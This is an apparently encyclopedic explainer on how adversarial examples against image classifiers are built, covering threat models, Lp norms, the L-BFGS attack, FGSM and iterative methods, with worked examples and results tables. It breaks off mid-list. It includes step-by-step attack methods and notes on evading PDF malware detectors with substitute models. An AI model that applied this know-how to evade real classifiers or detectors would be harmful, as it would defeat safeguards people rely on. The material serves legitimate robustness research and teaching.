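# How adversarial examples are constructed: attack methods from L-BFGS (2013) to adversarial patches (2017) and reprogramming (2018)

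## How an attack on an image classifier is described: goal, access and limits

An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most work on adversarial examples concerns images. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that a strong neural network labelled correctly and changed the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The network then mislabelled the photographs, in one case labelling a vehicle an ostrich. People had deliberately fooled learned models before this. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a gradient-based attack in 2013 independently of Szegedy's group. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complain that the many computer-vision papers since 2014 have led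 people to believe the field began then.

A description of an attack on an image classifier must include what the attacker wants the model to do, what the attacker knows about the model, and how far the attacker may change the input. Security researchers call this description a threat model.

The definition above is the broad one. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) recalled coining the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, where it meant a clean image plus a tiny change, and said he had come to prefer the broader sense. That sense still requires intent by the attacker, but the change need not be tiny. An input can also count without fooling the model; otherwise, every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. Many papers use a narrower test, which *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif,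 Bauer and Reiter, 2018) states formally: the model labels the original correctly, it labels the altered version differently, and the distance between the two is below some threshold. This test fits most of the methods from 2013 to 2017, but not the printed patches of Brown and colleagues (2017), which anyone can see.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a label. A greyscale image has one number per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), usually scaled from 0 to 1. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test set of 28-by-28-pixel images, is a list of 784 numbers. A neural network classifier passes the list through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its input by weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and biases are the model's parameters.

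The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses Z(x) for the logits of an image x and F(x) for its probabilities, so F(x) = softmax(Z(x)).

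A loss is a number that measures how wrong this output is for a given label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is the right answer and 2.41 if the third is.

Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the output backwards, to find how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. These rates form the gradient, and training moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can hold the parameters fixed and extend the same calculation to the pixels, which gives the input gradient, with one rate for each pixel value. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe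 the earlier attacks as applying training gradients to the input.

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer changes the pixels to raise the loss for the correct label, while one who wants a particular wrong answer changes them to lower the loss for that label. In a deep network, the gradient is reliable only near the image where the attacker computed it, so many methods take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

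### Goal and access

Papernot and colleagues sorted attackers along two axes, and later papers still borrow their vocabulary. The first axis is the goal, and it has four settings:

- Confidence reduction: the label may stay the same, but the model becomes less sure of it.
- Misclassification: the label changes to any other class.
- Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces some input, possibly a field of meaningless speckles, that the model assigns to a chosen class.
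- Source/target misclassification: the attacker starts from an input of one class and makes the model assign it to another chosen class.

The last two differ in whether there is an original image to preserve. Nguyen and colleagues had made noise-like pictures that a network confidently labelled as familiar objects, and these have no source class, whereas the vehicle misclassified as an ostrich does. Most later writers distinguish only untargeted attacks, which succeed if the classifier gives any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which succeed only if it gives a particular one. By a targeted attack they usually mean the source/target kind. The choice depends on what the attacker hopes to gain. Goodfellow points out that an intruder trying to get past a face-recognition door must be mistaken for someone with permission to enter.

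The second axis is access, which has five levels, given here roughly from strongest to weakest. The strongest attacker has the training data and the network architecture, knows the training algorithm and the loss, and can reproduce the whole system. Papernot and colleagues use "architecture" more broadly than usual, to include the value of every weight and bias as well as the layout of the layers. An attacker with only the architecture can therefore still run the network and differentiate it, which is enough for Papernot and colleagues' own attack, which alters a few chosen pixels. The third level is training data only, meaning a surrogate set drawn from the same distribution. This attacker can train a common type of network on the surrogate set and attack that network instead. An attacker with an oracle can submit inputs, read the outputs and choose the next input accordingly, perhaps with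 a cap on the number of tries. The weakest attacker has only samples, which are pairs of inputs and outputs that somebody else chose. Papernot and colleagues expected these to be useful only in very large quantities.

They acknowledge that the order is loose. Goodfellow observes that an attacker who trains a stand-in on separate data depends partly on luck, while one who can query the attacked model can work to make the stand-in a better copy. In that respect, the oracle may be more useful than the surrogate data ranked above it.

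Later authors mostly reduce the five levels to two, white-box for an attacker who has the model's parameters and black-box for one who does not, and call cases in between "gray-box". These terms are not used consistently. NIST's general definition of a white-box attack includes knowledge of the training data, but its account of white-box attacks on deployed models requires only the architecture and parameters. The second usage suits gradient methods better, since computing an input gradient requires the parameters but not the training data. "Black-box" covers an even wider range of access. NIST separates attackers who see the model's scores from those who see only the final label, and Goodfellow asks authors who use the word to state exactly what access they mean.

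All these attackers act after training has finished. Someone who tampers with the training data is carrying out a poisoning attack, a separate subject.

### The limit, and three ways to measure it

Papernot and colleagues express the limit on the size of the change in their formula rather than on an axis of their taxonomy diagram. The formula seeks the smallest perturbation δ (the altered input minus the original) for which F(X + δ) is the output the attacker wants. The other common formulation fixes a perturbation budget ε in advance and seeks the perturbation no larger than ε that makes the loss highest. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found a fixed budget in nearly every paper they surveyed on defences against small perturbations. Results from the two formulations can't be compared directly, because the first gives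 a distance for each image and the second gives a success rate at a given ε.

Both formulations need a measure of size, which mathematicians call a norm. Three are in wide use.

L0 is the number of values that change, regardless of how much each one changes. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its channels change. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any one value, regardless of how many others change. Papers often state L-infinity budgets in steps of 1/255 because an ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. A budget of 8/255 is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

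A classifier small enough to work by hand shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose an image has four pixels and the model computes

score = 4x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 0.6,

answering "A" when the score is positive and "B" when it is negative. The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5) scores 2.4 − 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 2, so the model answers "A". The attacker wants to bring the score down to zero, after which the slightest further push gives "B". Because the model is linear, the gradient of the score is the list of weights (4, −2, 1, 1) at every point, and a perturbation changes the score by exactly the sum of each weight times the change to its pixel. That sum has to equal −2.

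For a given L2 length, the perturbation that lowers the score most points in the opposite direction to the weights. The squares of the weights add up to 22, so the attacker subtracts 2/22 of each weight from its corresponding pixel. The resulting change has length 2/√22, or about 0.43.

An L-infinity limit of ε lets every pixel change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. So the attacker changes every pixel by the full ε, each in the direction that lowers the score. The score drops by ε(4 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 8ε, so the required drop of 2 gives ε = 0.25.

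Under L0, the attacker wants to change as few pixels as possible. Lowering the first pixel by 0.5 is enough on its own. No other single pixel would work, because the second would have to rise to 1.3, and the third and fourth would have to fall below zero.

| Measure kept small | Change to the pixels | Altered input | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.36, +0.18, −0.09, −0.09) | (0.24, 0.48, 0.21, 0.41) | 4 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
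| L-infinity | (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | (0.35, 0.55, 0.05, 0.25) | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| L0 | (−0.50, 0, 0, 0) | (0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.50) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Each measure therefore leads to its own kind of attack. An L2 attack spreads the change in proportion to the gradient, an L-infinity attack uses only the gradient's signs, and an L0 attack changes only the few pixels with the most influence. The choice of norm matters to someone constructing an attack mainly because it determines the direction in which to move. Apart from that effect, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) treats the choice as a technicality of little practical importance.

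### Small norms and human eyes

None of the three definitions refers to a viewer, but researchers came to treat a small norm as meaning that a person would not notice the change. One reason is the 2013 result, which was striking because the altered photographs looked untouched. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not react to a perturbation whose every element is smaller than that. This argument favours L-infinity, but it does not cover the budgets of 8/255 and 16/255 that researchers now commonly use.

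Keeping the change small is also practical, because a slightly altered image can keep the original's label. Asking people to label every altered image would be slow and expensive. Goodfellow calls this set-up a "toy game" for basic research. He argues that ε should ideally be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows, rather than small enough to make the change invisible, and he prefers L-infinity for that reason. In his MNIST comparison, random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 readable but moves it an L2 distance of 4.8, while a 4 and a 9 from the data set are only 2.83 apart. Under L-infinity, the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the original and the nearest digit of another class is 0.76 away, so the readable 4 is the closer of the two, as it should be.

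*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports that 27 of 32 papers surveyed used pixel norms, and that half of those 27 did so because other papers had.

Two images can look alike even when the measured distance between them is large, and they can look different when it is small. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value, but hardly anyone will notice. Sharif and colleagues report that after a slight shift and rotation of two 32-by-32-pixel images, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values in each had changed, and the L-infinity distance from the original was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1.

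An image can also be close to the original in Lp distance and still look different to people. Sharif and colleagues tested this by asking 399 people what each picture showed. For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels, until both the network and a human reader would get them wrong. Participants named 95% of the untouched digits correctly and 3% of the edited ones. On small colour photographs with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, participants' accuracy fell from 91% to 36% when the researchers steered the perturbation towards visible damage, and to 79% when they steered it away. These results show that the limits permit such images but, as Sharif and colleagues acknowledge, not that ordinary attacks produce them. The limit of 0.1 is also about three times the 8/255 used in recent work.

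At smaller budgets, whether people notice the change depends on the image and the method. In a user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers tried to pick the altered face from a pair. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compares four attacks at the same L-infinity budget of 16/255. Ten viewers were asked to pick the 20 most altered of 40 images, and they picked 84% of the images from one attack but only about 30% from each of two others. Because all 40 images were altered, these percentages are not detection rates, but they do show that attacks with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are.

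Some recent authors are more careful about calling perturbations imperceptible. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, does not call its perturbations imperceptible at any budget of 8/255 or more. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) list image-quality scores that researchers use to judge visibility, including SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. Such scores have the same problem as the norms. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.36 between a picture and a slightly shifted and rotated copy.

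A change that looks like harmless noise may still affect people. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed participants two nearly identical versions of one picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. Even with limits on the change as low as 2/255, participants were slightly but reliably more likely to choose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat".

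Gilmer and colleagues raise the more basic objection that real attackers seldom need their changes to go unnoticed. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or re-film a television to get past copyright filters, and their audience does not mind. Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. They looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling case. Gilmer and colleagues think looser limits are more realistic. The attacker might have to preserve the content, or avoid arousing suspicion, or might be free to submit any input.

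## Szegedy et al. (2013): the smallest change, found by L-BFGS

A linear spam filter gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message, so a spammer can evade it by misspelling the words most indicative of spam and adding harmless ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) credits the first studies of such attacks to Dalvi and colleagues and to Lowd and Meek. To keep the message readable, the attacker changed the words with the largest weights first, which is the L0 strategy from the four-pixel example above.

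Some researchers hoped that non-linear classifiers would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear detector. According to Biggio and Roli, that attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for non-linear ones. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), including Šrndić and Laskov, then published a better attack in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. The attack assumes that the detector computes a score g(x), which is positive for malicious files. The attacker minimises g(x) while keeping x within a fixed distance of the original file. In each round, the attacker moves x a small step against the gradient of g and, if x is then too far from the original, moves it back to the edge of the allowed region.

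In the PDF experiments the detector counted keywords, and the attacker could only add them, because removing objects from a PDF tends to break it. Between 5 and 10 additions almost always got a malicious file past a linear detector. Neural networks were harder to evade, because far from the boundary their score was nearly flat and the gradient gave no useful direction. An extra term that pulled the file towards known harmless files mostly solved this. Attacks worked nearly as well when they were computed on a substitute model trained on only 100 files that the real detector had labelled.

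Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, came to gradient-based attacks for a different reason. They wanted to know what image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would turn one class into another. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected the object or its background to change visibly. Their formulation also reverses the one for PDF files by fixing the label the attacker wants and minimising the distance from the original image.

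### Trading distance against loss

Let f(x) be the label that the network gives an image x with m pixel values, and let l be the wrong label the attacker has chosen. The attacker looks for the perturbation r that solves

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The second condition keeps every pixel value in the legal range. The first is awkward, because a label stays the same as the pixels change and then jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss for label l, which falls smoothly as the network comes to favour l:

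minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. For a fixed c, this is an ordinary minimisation problem, which Szegedy et al. solved with L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a standard optimisation algorithm.

Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. Newton's method also uses the curvature, meaning how fast each slope changes as each pixel changes, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. But the full table of curvatures is enormous. Tabacof and Valle (2015), who repeated the attack in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, used colour images with 146,523 values, for which the table would have more than 21 billion entries. L-BFGS never builds this table. It stores the last few steps and the change in the gradient over each, and uses these pairs to estimate which way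 to go next. Tabacof and Valle stored 15 pairs and allowed at most 150 rounds. Like Szegedy's group, they used a "box-constrained" version, which also keeps pixel values within their range. Every round needs the input gradient, so this is a white-box attack.

That leaves the choice of c. Szegedy and colleagues write that they search for the minimum c > 0 at which the resulting image gets label l. Taken literally, this is backwards. The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows why. Its score at the starting image is 2, which means "A", and the attacker wants "B". Take the probability of "B" to be 1/(1 + e^score) and use cross-entropy as the loss. The best perturbation for each c is then:

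| c | Length of the change | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.59 | −0.75 | B |
| 2.0 | 0.49 | −0.30 | B |
| 2.3 | 0.43 | −0.04 | B |
| 3.0 | 0.30 | +0.57 | A |

Raising c increases the penalty on distortion, so the change shrinks until, at about c = 2.35, it is too small to alter the label. The smallest successful change therefore comes from the largest c that still works. Lowering c only lengthens the perturbation, pushing the image further into "B" than necessary, and there is no smallest successful c.

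The same holds for any loss. Suppose r₁ is the best perturbation for c₁ and r₂ is the best for a larger constant c₂. Then

c₁|r₁| + loss(r₁) ≤ c₁|r₂| + loss(r₂)

c₂|r₂| + loss(r₂) ≤ c₂|r₁| + loss(r₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling the losses leaves (c₂ − c₁)|r₂| ≤ (c₂ − c₁)|r₁|, so r₂ cannot be longer than r₁.

The published perturbations are so small that the slip is presumably in the text, not the code, but others have repeated it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, also puts c on the distortion and describes increasing it until the attack succeeds. Tabacof and Valle put their constant, C, on the loss instead, so the lowest C that works is the best one. They start with a tiny C, at which the attack fails because the perturbation that minimizes the objective is almost zero, and double it until the network gives the label they want. Then they bisect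 the range between a value that failed and one that worked, testing the midpoint each time and keeping the half where the attack goes from failing to working. Each run of L-BFGS starts from the last successful perturbation, which saves time.

Even with c chosen correctly, the result is approximate. The method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but a deep network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point. The distances it finds are therefore upper bounds on the smallest possible distance, and Carlini and Wagner later found smaller perturbations with a better search.

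### Ostriches and digits

The best-known results are for AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition competition. Szegedy and colleagues altered correctly classified photographs until AlexNet labelled every one of them an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065. This is the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and it equals less than two of the 256 levels in an image file. They chose the published examples at random and report that the attack succeeded on every image and network they tried. One of those networks had about a billion parameters and was trained on 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a car detector on its output, and small perturbations made the detector miss cars it had previously recognised.

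The measurements on MNIST digits are more systematic and cover six models: three linear classifiers, two networks with two hidden layers, and a classifier built on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input). The attack reduced all six to 0% accuracy on the training digits, at average distortions between 0.058 and 0.14. Multiplying by 28, the square root of the number of pixels, converts these figures to L2 lengths of about 1.6 to 3.9. The changes to digits are therefore much easier to see than those to photographs. For comparison, the 4 and the 9 in Goodfellow's example are 2.83 apart.

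Random noise of similar size does almost nothing, so the direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. With Gaussian noise of 0.1, the two networks with hidden layers still made no errors, although adversarial perturbations of 0.058 and 0.065 had made them misclassify every digit. Noise of 0.3 gave them error rates of 5% and 4.3%. At a noise level of 1, people can hardly read the digits, yet a network still got 51% right.

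Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is a simple defence. For the linear classifiers, the strongest setting raised the distortion needed to fool them from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error on ordinary test digits from 7.4% to 20%.

Szegedy's group also tried training on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of them into the training data and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% with weight decay alone. They only saw an improvement when they also perturbed the outputs of the hidden layers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* notes that running L-BFGS inside the training loop took so much computation that it was hard to experiment further.

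### The first transfer measurements

If each perturbation exploited an accident of one training run, it should have no effect on another network. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by feeding the examples made for each MNIST model to the other five. Some of the resulting error rates are weak evidence that the examples transfer. The linear classifier with the strongest weight decay got 21.1% of one set wrong, but it also gets 21.2% of the unaltered training digits wrong. The clearest evidence comes from the two networks with hidden layers, which make no errors on unaltered training digits. The smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for the larger one, while the larger misclassified only 6.6% of those made for the smaller. Both networks misclassified nearly half of the examples with the largest distortion, 0.14.

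A second experiment changed the training data as well. Szegedy et al. split the 60,000 training digits into two halves that shared no images, trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and one on the second, and perturbed the test digits. Since the perturbations averaged only about 0.06, they also enlarged them to 0.1. They call this a 40% increase, though it is closer to two-thirds. In the table, each network's name gives its layer sizes, and each cell shows the error rate at 0.06 and then at 0.1.

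| Examples made for | 100-100-10, first half | 123-456-10, first half | 100-100-10, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 100%, 100% | 26.2%, 98% | 5.9%, 43% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 6.25%, 96% | 100%, 100% | 5.1%, 22% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 8.2%, 27% | 8.2%, 50% | 100%, 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.2%, 2.6% | 2.6%, 2.8% | 2.4%, 2.7% |

All three networks get about 2% of unaltered test digits wrong, so an error rate of 5.9% is only a small increase. Scaled to 0.1, the same perturbations raise the error to 43%, while noise of that size has almost no effect. The attack stops as soon as an image crosses the first network's boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary will often still classify that image correctly. An attacker who wants transfer should therefore go well past the boundary. Biggio and colleagues had avoided minimal changes for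 a similar reason, arguing that a defender could undo them by moving the decision threshold slightly. These tests count any wrong answer as an error, so they do not show whether the second network gives the label the attacker chose.

Biggio and Roli claim priority for the PDF experiments with a substitute model, which came earlier in the same year. Those experiments kept the type of classifier the same and changed only its training data. Szegedy's group also varied the architecture and found that the perturbations still transferred.

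### How much each layer can magnify a change

A tiny perturbation can only have a large effect on the output if the layers magnify it. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on this magnification for AlexNet. A layer has Lipschitz bound L if changing its input by a vector of length d never changes its output by more than L × d. The biases cancel in the difference between two outputs, and AlexNet's non-linear function, which sets negative values to zero, cannot push two numbers further apart. Only the layer's weight matrix can magnify a difference, and its largest singular value is the maximum factor by which it can stretch any vector. The bounds for successive layers multiply, because each layer can stretch what the previous one has already stretched.

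For AlexNet's five convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the image, the bounds are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11. For the three fully connected layers, they are 3.12, 4 and 4. The product of all eight bounds is about 793,000, which excludes the normalisation steps because they need a separate bound.

An upper bound like this can prove that a network is safe, but not that it is vulnerable. Suppose the top logit leads the runner-up by 10. To change the label, the vector of logits has to move by at least 10/√2, or about 7.1, so no perturbation shorter than 7.1/793,000, or about 0.000009, can succeed. That length is far less than one grey level in a single pixel, so the guarantee covers no change that an ordinary image file could store. A much smaller product would have made the guarantee useful, which is why the paper proposes penalising these bounds during training.

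Szegedy and colleagues stress that the large product does not show that adversarial examples exist. A perturbation would be magnified by the full 793,000 only if it reached every layer in exactly the direction that layer stretches most. Later measurements suggest that the actual magnification is far smaller. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) gives a product of 2,510 for the convolutional layers of another trained copy of AlexNet, but the largest magnification it reports around any of 500 real images is 1.44. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) tested a ten-layer network with only two inputs, which was small enough to search on a grid. The product was 19,248, while the search found a true maximum magnification of about 17. They also proved that computing this maximum exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks,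 which in practice rules it out for large ones.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi raises a different objection in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). He argues that a Lipschitz constant describes the whole input space, whereas adversarial examples concern what happens close to particular images.

### Pockets, and what replaced them

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for how the networks could make these errors despite their high accuracy on ordinary test images. Adversarial examples might sit in "pockets" of very low probability, so that a test set almost never contains one. These pockets might also be "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that an adversarial example lies close to almost every image. They said that they did not understand the matter deeply.

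Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, built a classifier that behaves this way. It labels numbers as positive or negative correctly, except that it gets every rational number wrong. A number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes any random test, yet there are errors arbitrarily close to every number. This shows that the analogy is at least consistent. But Tanay and Griffin ask why training would ever produce such a strange rule, and the 2013 paper gives no mechanism beyond the networks' non-linearity.

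Taken literally, the analogy with the rational numbers also conflicts with the paper's Lipschitz analysis. If the top logit has any lead, a finite Lipschitz bound guarantees a small region around the image with no errors in it. Rational numbers, however, occur in every interval, no matter how small. At most, the pockets could be very numerous and very close.

Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial regions are tiny as well by adding random noise to adversarial images and checking whether the wrong label remained. Moving an image completely out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had moved it in. The adversarial images were clearly not isolated points, although the correctly classified originals were even more stable. Regions of that size also make transfer less surprising, since a second network's boundary can differ somewhat and still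 leave the image on the wrong side.

Most later explanations did not rely on pockets. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed adversarial examples to the networks' near-linear behaviour (see the next section). Tanay and Griffin rejected that explanation too. They picture natural images on a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. The boundary between two classes crosses the sheet in a sensible place, but it can tilt so far that it stays close to the sheet for a long way. A short step off the sheet in the right direction then crosses the boundary, but a random step almost never goes that way.

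Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) give the most direct evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in strange pockets, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If the boundary is flat, the error rate under random noise determines the distance to the nearest error. Take an image with 3,072 values and add Gaussian noise of 0.1 per value. A typical noisy copy lies 5.54 from the original. If 1% of such copies get the wrong label, a flat boundary must pass only 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer. They measured both quantities for several networks and found that most images were close to the flat-boundary prediction. The fit is loose for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the prediction was 0.246 and a targeted attack found an error at 0.189, but an untargeted attack found another wrong class at 0.024.

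Later studies disagree about the "low probability" half of the original idea. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites one that detected adversarial digits by their low probability and another that found adversarial examples in regions of high probability. The "many pockets" half has regained some support. *Multi-attacks* (2023) reports single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different images, make the classifier assign each one a separately chosen class. From this the paper estimates, using what it calls a toy theory, that roughly 10^100 distinct class regions surround every image. A purely linear classifier with 1,000 classes divides image space into at most 1,000 regions, so flat boundaries cannot be the full explanation. The result does not contradict Ford's group, which measured only the distance to the nearest error.

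There is still no agreed explanation. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews proofs that close errors become unavoidable as the number of pixels grows, provided that the images are spread out enough. Ford and colleagues point out that such proofs typically concern simplified distributions, not real photographs. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) show in synthetic settings that overlap between a network's internal representations is enough on its own to make it vulnerable. A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let their representations overlap, so changing one also shifts others. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still calls the geometric reasons "mysterious".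 It proposes that the set of images a network accepts as, say, a cat has far more dimensions than the set a person would accept, and finds that this is true even of networks trained to resist attack.

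## The fast gradient sign method and its repeated forms

L-BFGS attacks are slow because they can need hundreds of input gradients for a single image. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave a method that needs only one. They derived it from a new explanation of adversarial examples, that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

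### How small changes add up

If an attacker adds a perturbation η to an image, the score of a linear model with weights w₁ to wₙ changes by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ. Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε. Each term can then add at most ε times the absolute value of its weight, which happens when the pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of the weight's sign. The largest possible increase is therefore

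ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn,

where n is the number of pixels and m is the average absolute weight. The L-infinity size of the perturbation is ε however many pixels there are, but its effect grows in proportion to n.

The attack on the four-pixel classifier needed ε = 0.25. With 4,000 pixels and weights of the same average size, ε = 0.00025, about a sixteenth of one grey level, would lower the score by the same amount.

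Random noise has little effect on the score because random changes agree with the signs of the weights about half the time, so most of their effects cancel in the same sum. If an image has 3,072 values and all the weights have the same magnitude w, random changes of ±ε typically shift the score by about 55εw (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072), while the best perturbation shifts it by 3,072εw.

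The argument is incomplete, though, because the score of the unaltered image is a sum over the same pixels, and the margin the attacker has to overcome may therefore also grow with n. Extra pixels make a linear model more vulnerable only if that margin grows more slowly than the largest change the attacker can make to the score.

### One step

Deep networks are not linear, but many consist largely of linear pieces. The rectified linear unit, for example, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Designers favour such units because they make networks easier to train. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy therefore treated the loss J for the correct label y as if it were linear around the image x:

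J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + … + gₙηₙ,

where g is the input gradient. This is the earlier problem with g in place of w, so it has the same solution:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker runs backpropagation once to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, keeps only the sign of each component, and moves each pixel value by ε in that direction. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

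If the four-pixel classifier's probability of "A" is 1/(1 + e^−score), then at the starting score of 2 the cross-entropy loss for "A" falls at a rate of 0.12 as the score rises. Multiplying the weights (4, −2, 1, 1) by −0.12 gives the input gradient, (−0.48, +0.24, −0.12, −0.12). With ε = 0.25, FGSM changes the pixels by (−0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25), the same as the L-infinity answer found earlier. The gradient's signs are the same at every point, so a single step is the best possible attack on a two-class linear model.

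The best-known FGSM example is a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The step was ε = 0.007, about one grey level after GoogLeNet rescales the pixel values.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also reports error rates on whole test sets. CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A maxout network is built from units that output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network responds only to inputs close to stored templates.

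| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier without hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A change of 0.25 is easy to see, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white, so people can still read the digits. The CIFAR-10 figure uses rescaled pixel values, so it can't be compared directly with budgets on the 0-to-1 scale.

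The success of such a crude step is evidence for the linear explanation. The RBF network, the least linear of the four, was the only one with low confidence in its mistakes. When Goodfellow's team varied ε for a single digit, the logits changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε instead of appearing only at isolated values.

Linearity could also explain transfer, since models that learn similar weights from similar data would share weaknesses. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. The difference fits the explanation, but even 54.3% is far above the roughly 11% expected if wrong labels were spread evenly over the nine other digits. Goodfellow's team took this to mean that the RBF network is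 partly linear too.

### Repeating the step

If a network were exactly linear, the gradient would have the same signs everywhere, and many small steps would end at the same image as one large step. Any improvement from repeating the step therefore comes from the network's non-linearity.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the repeated version in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, better known for its test with printed photographs. They called it the basic iterative method. It works on pixel values from 0 to 255:

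1. Start with the original image X.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Clip every value so that it is within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.
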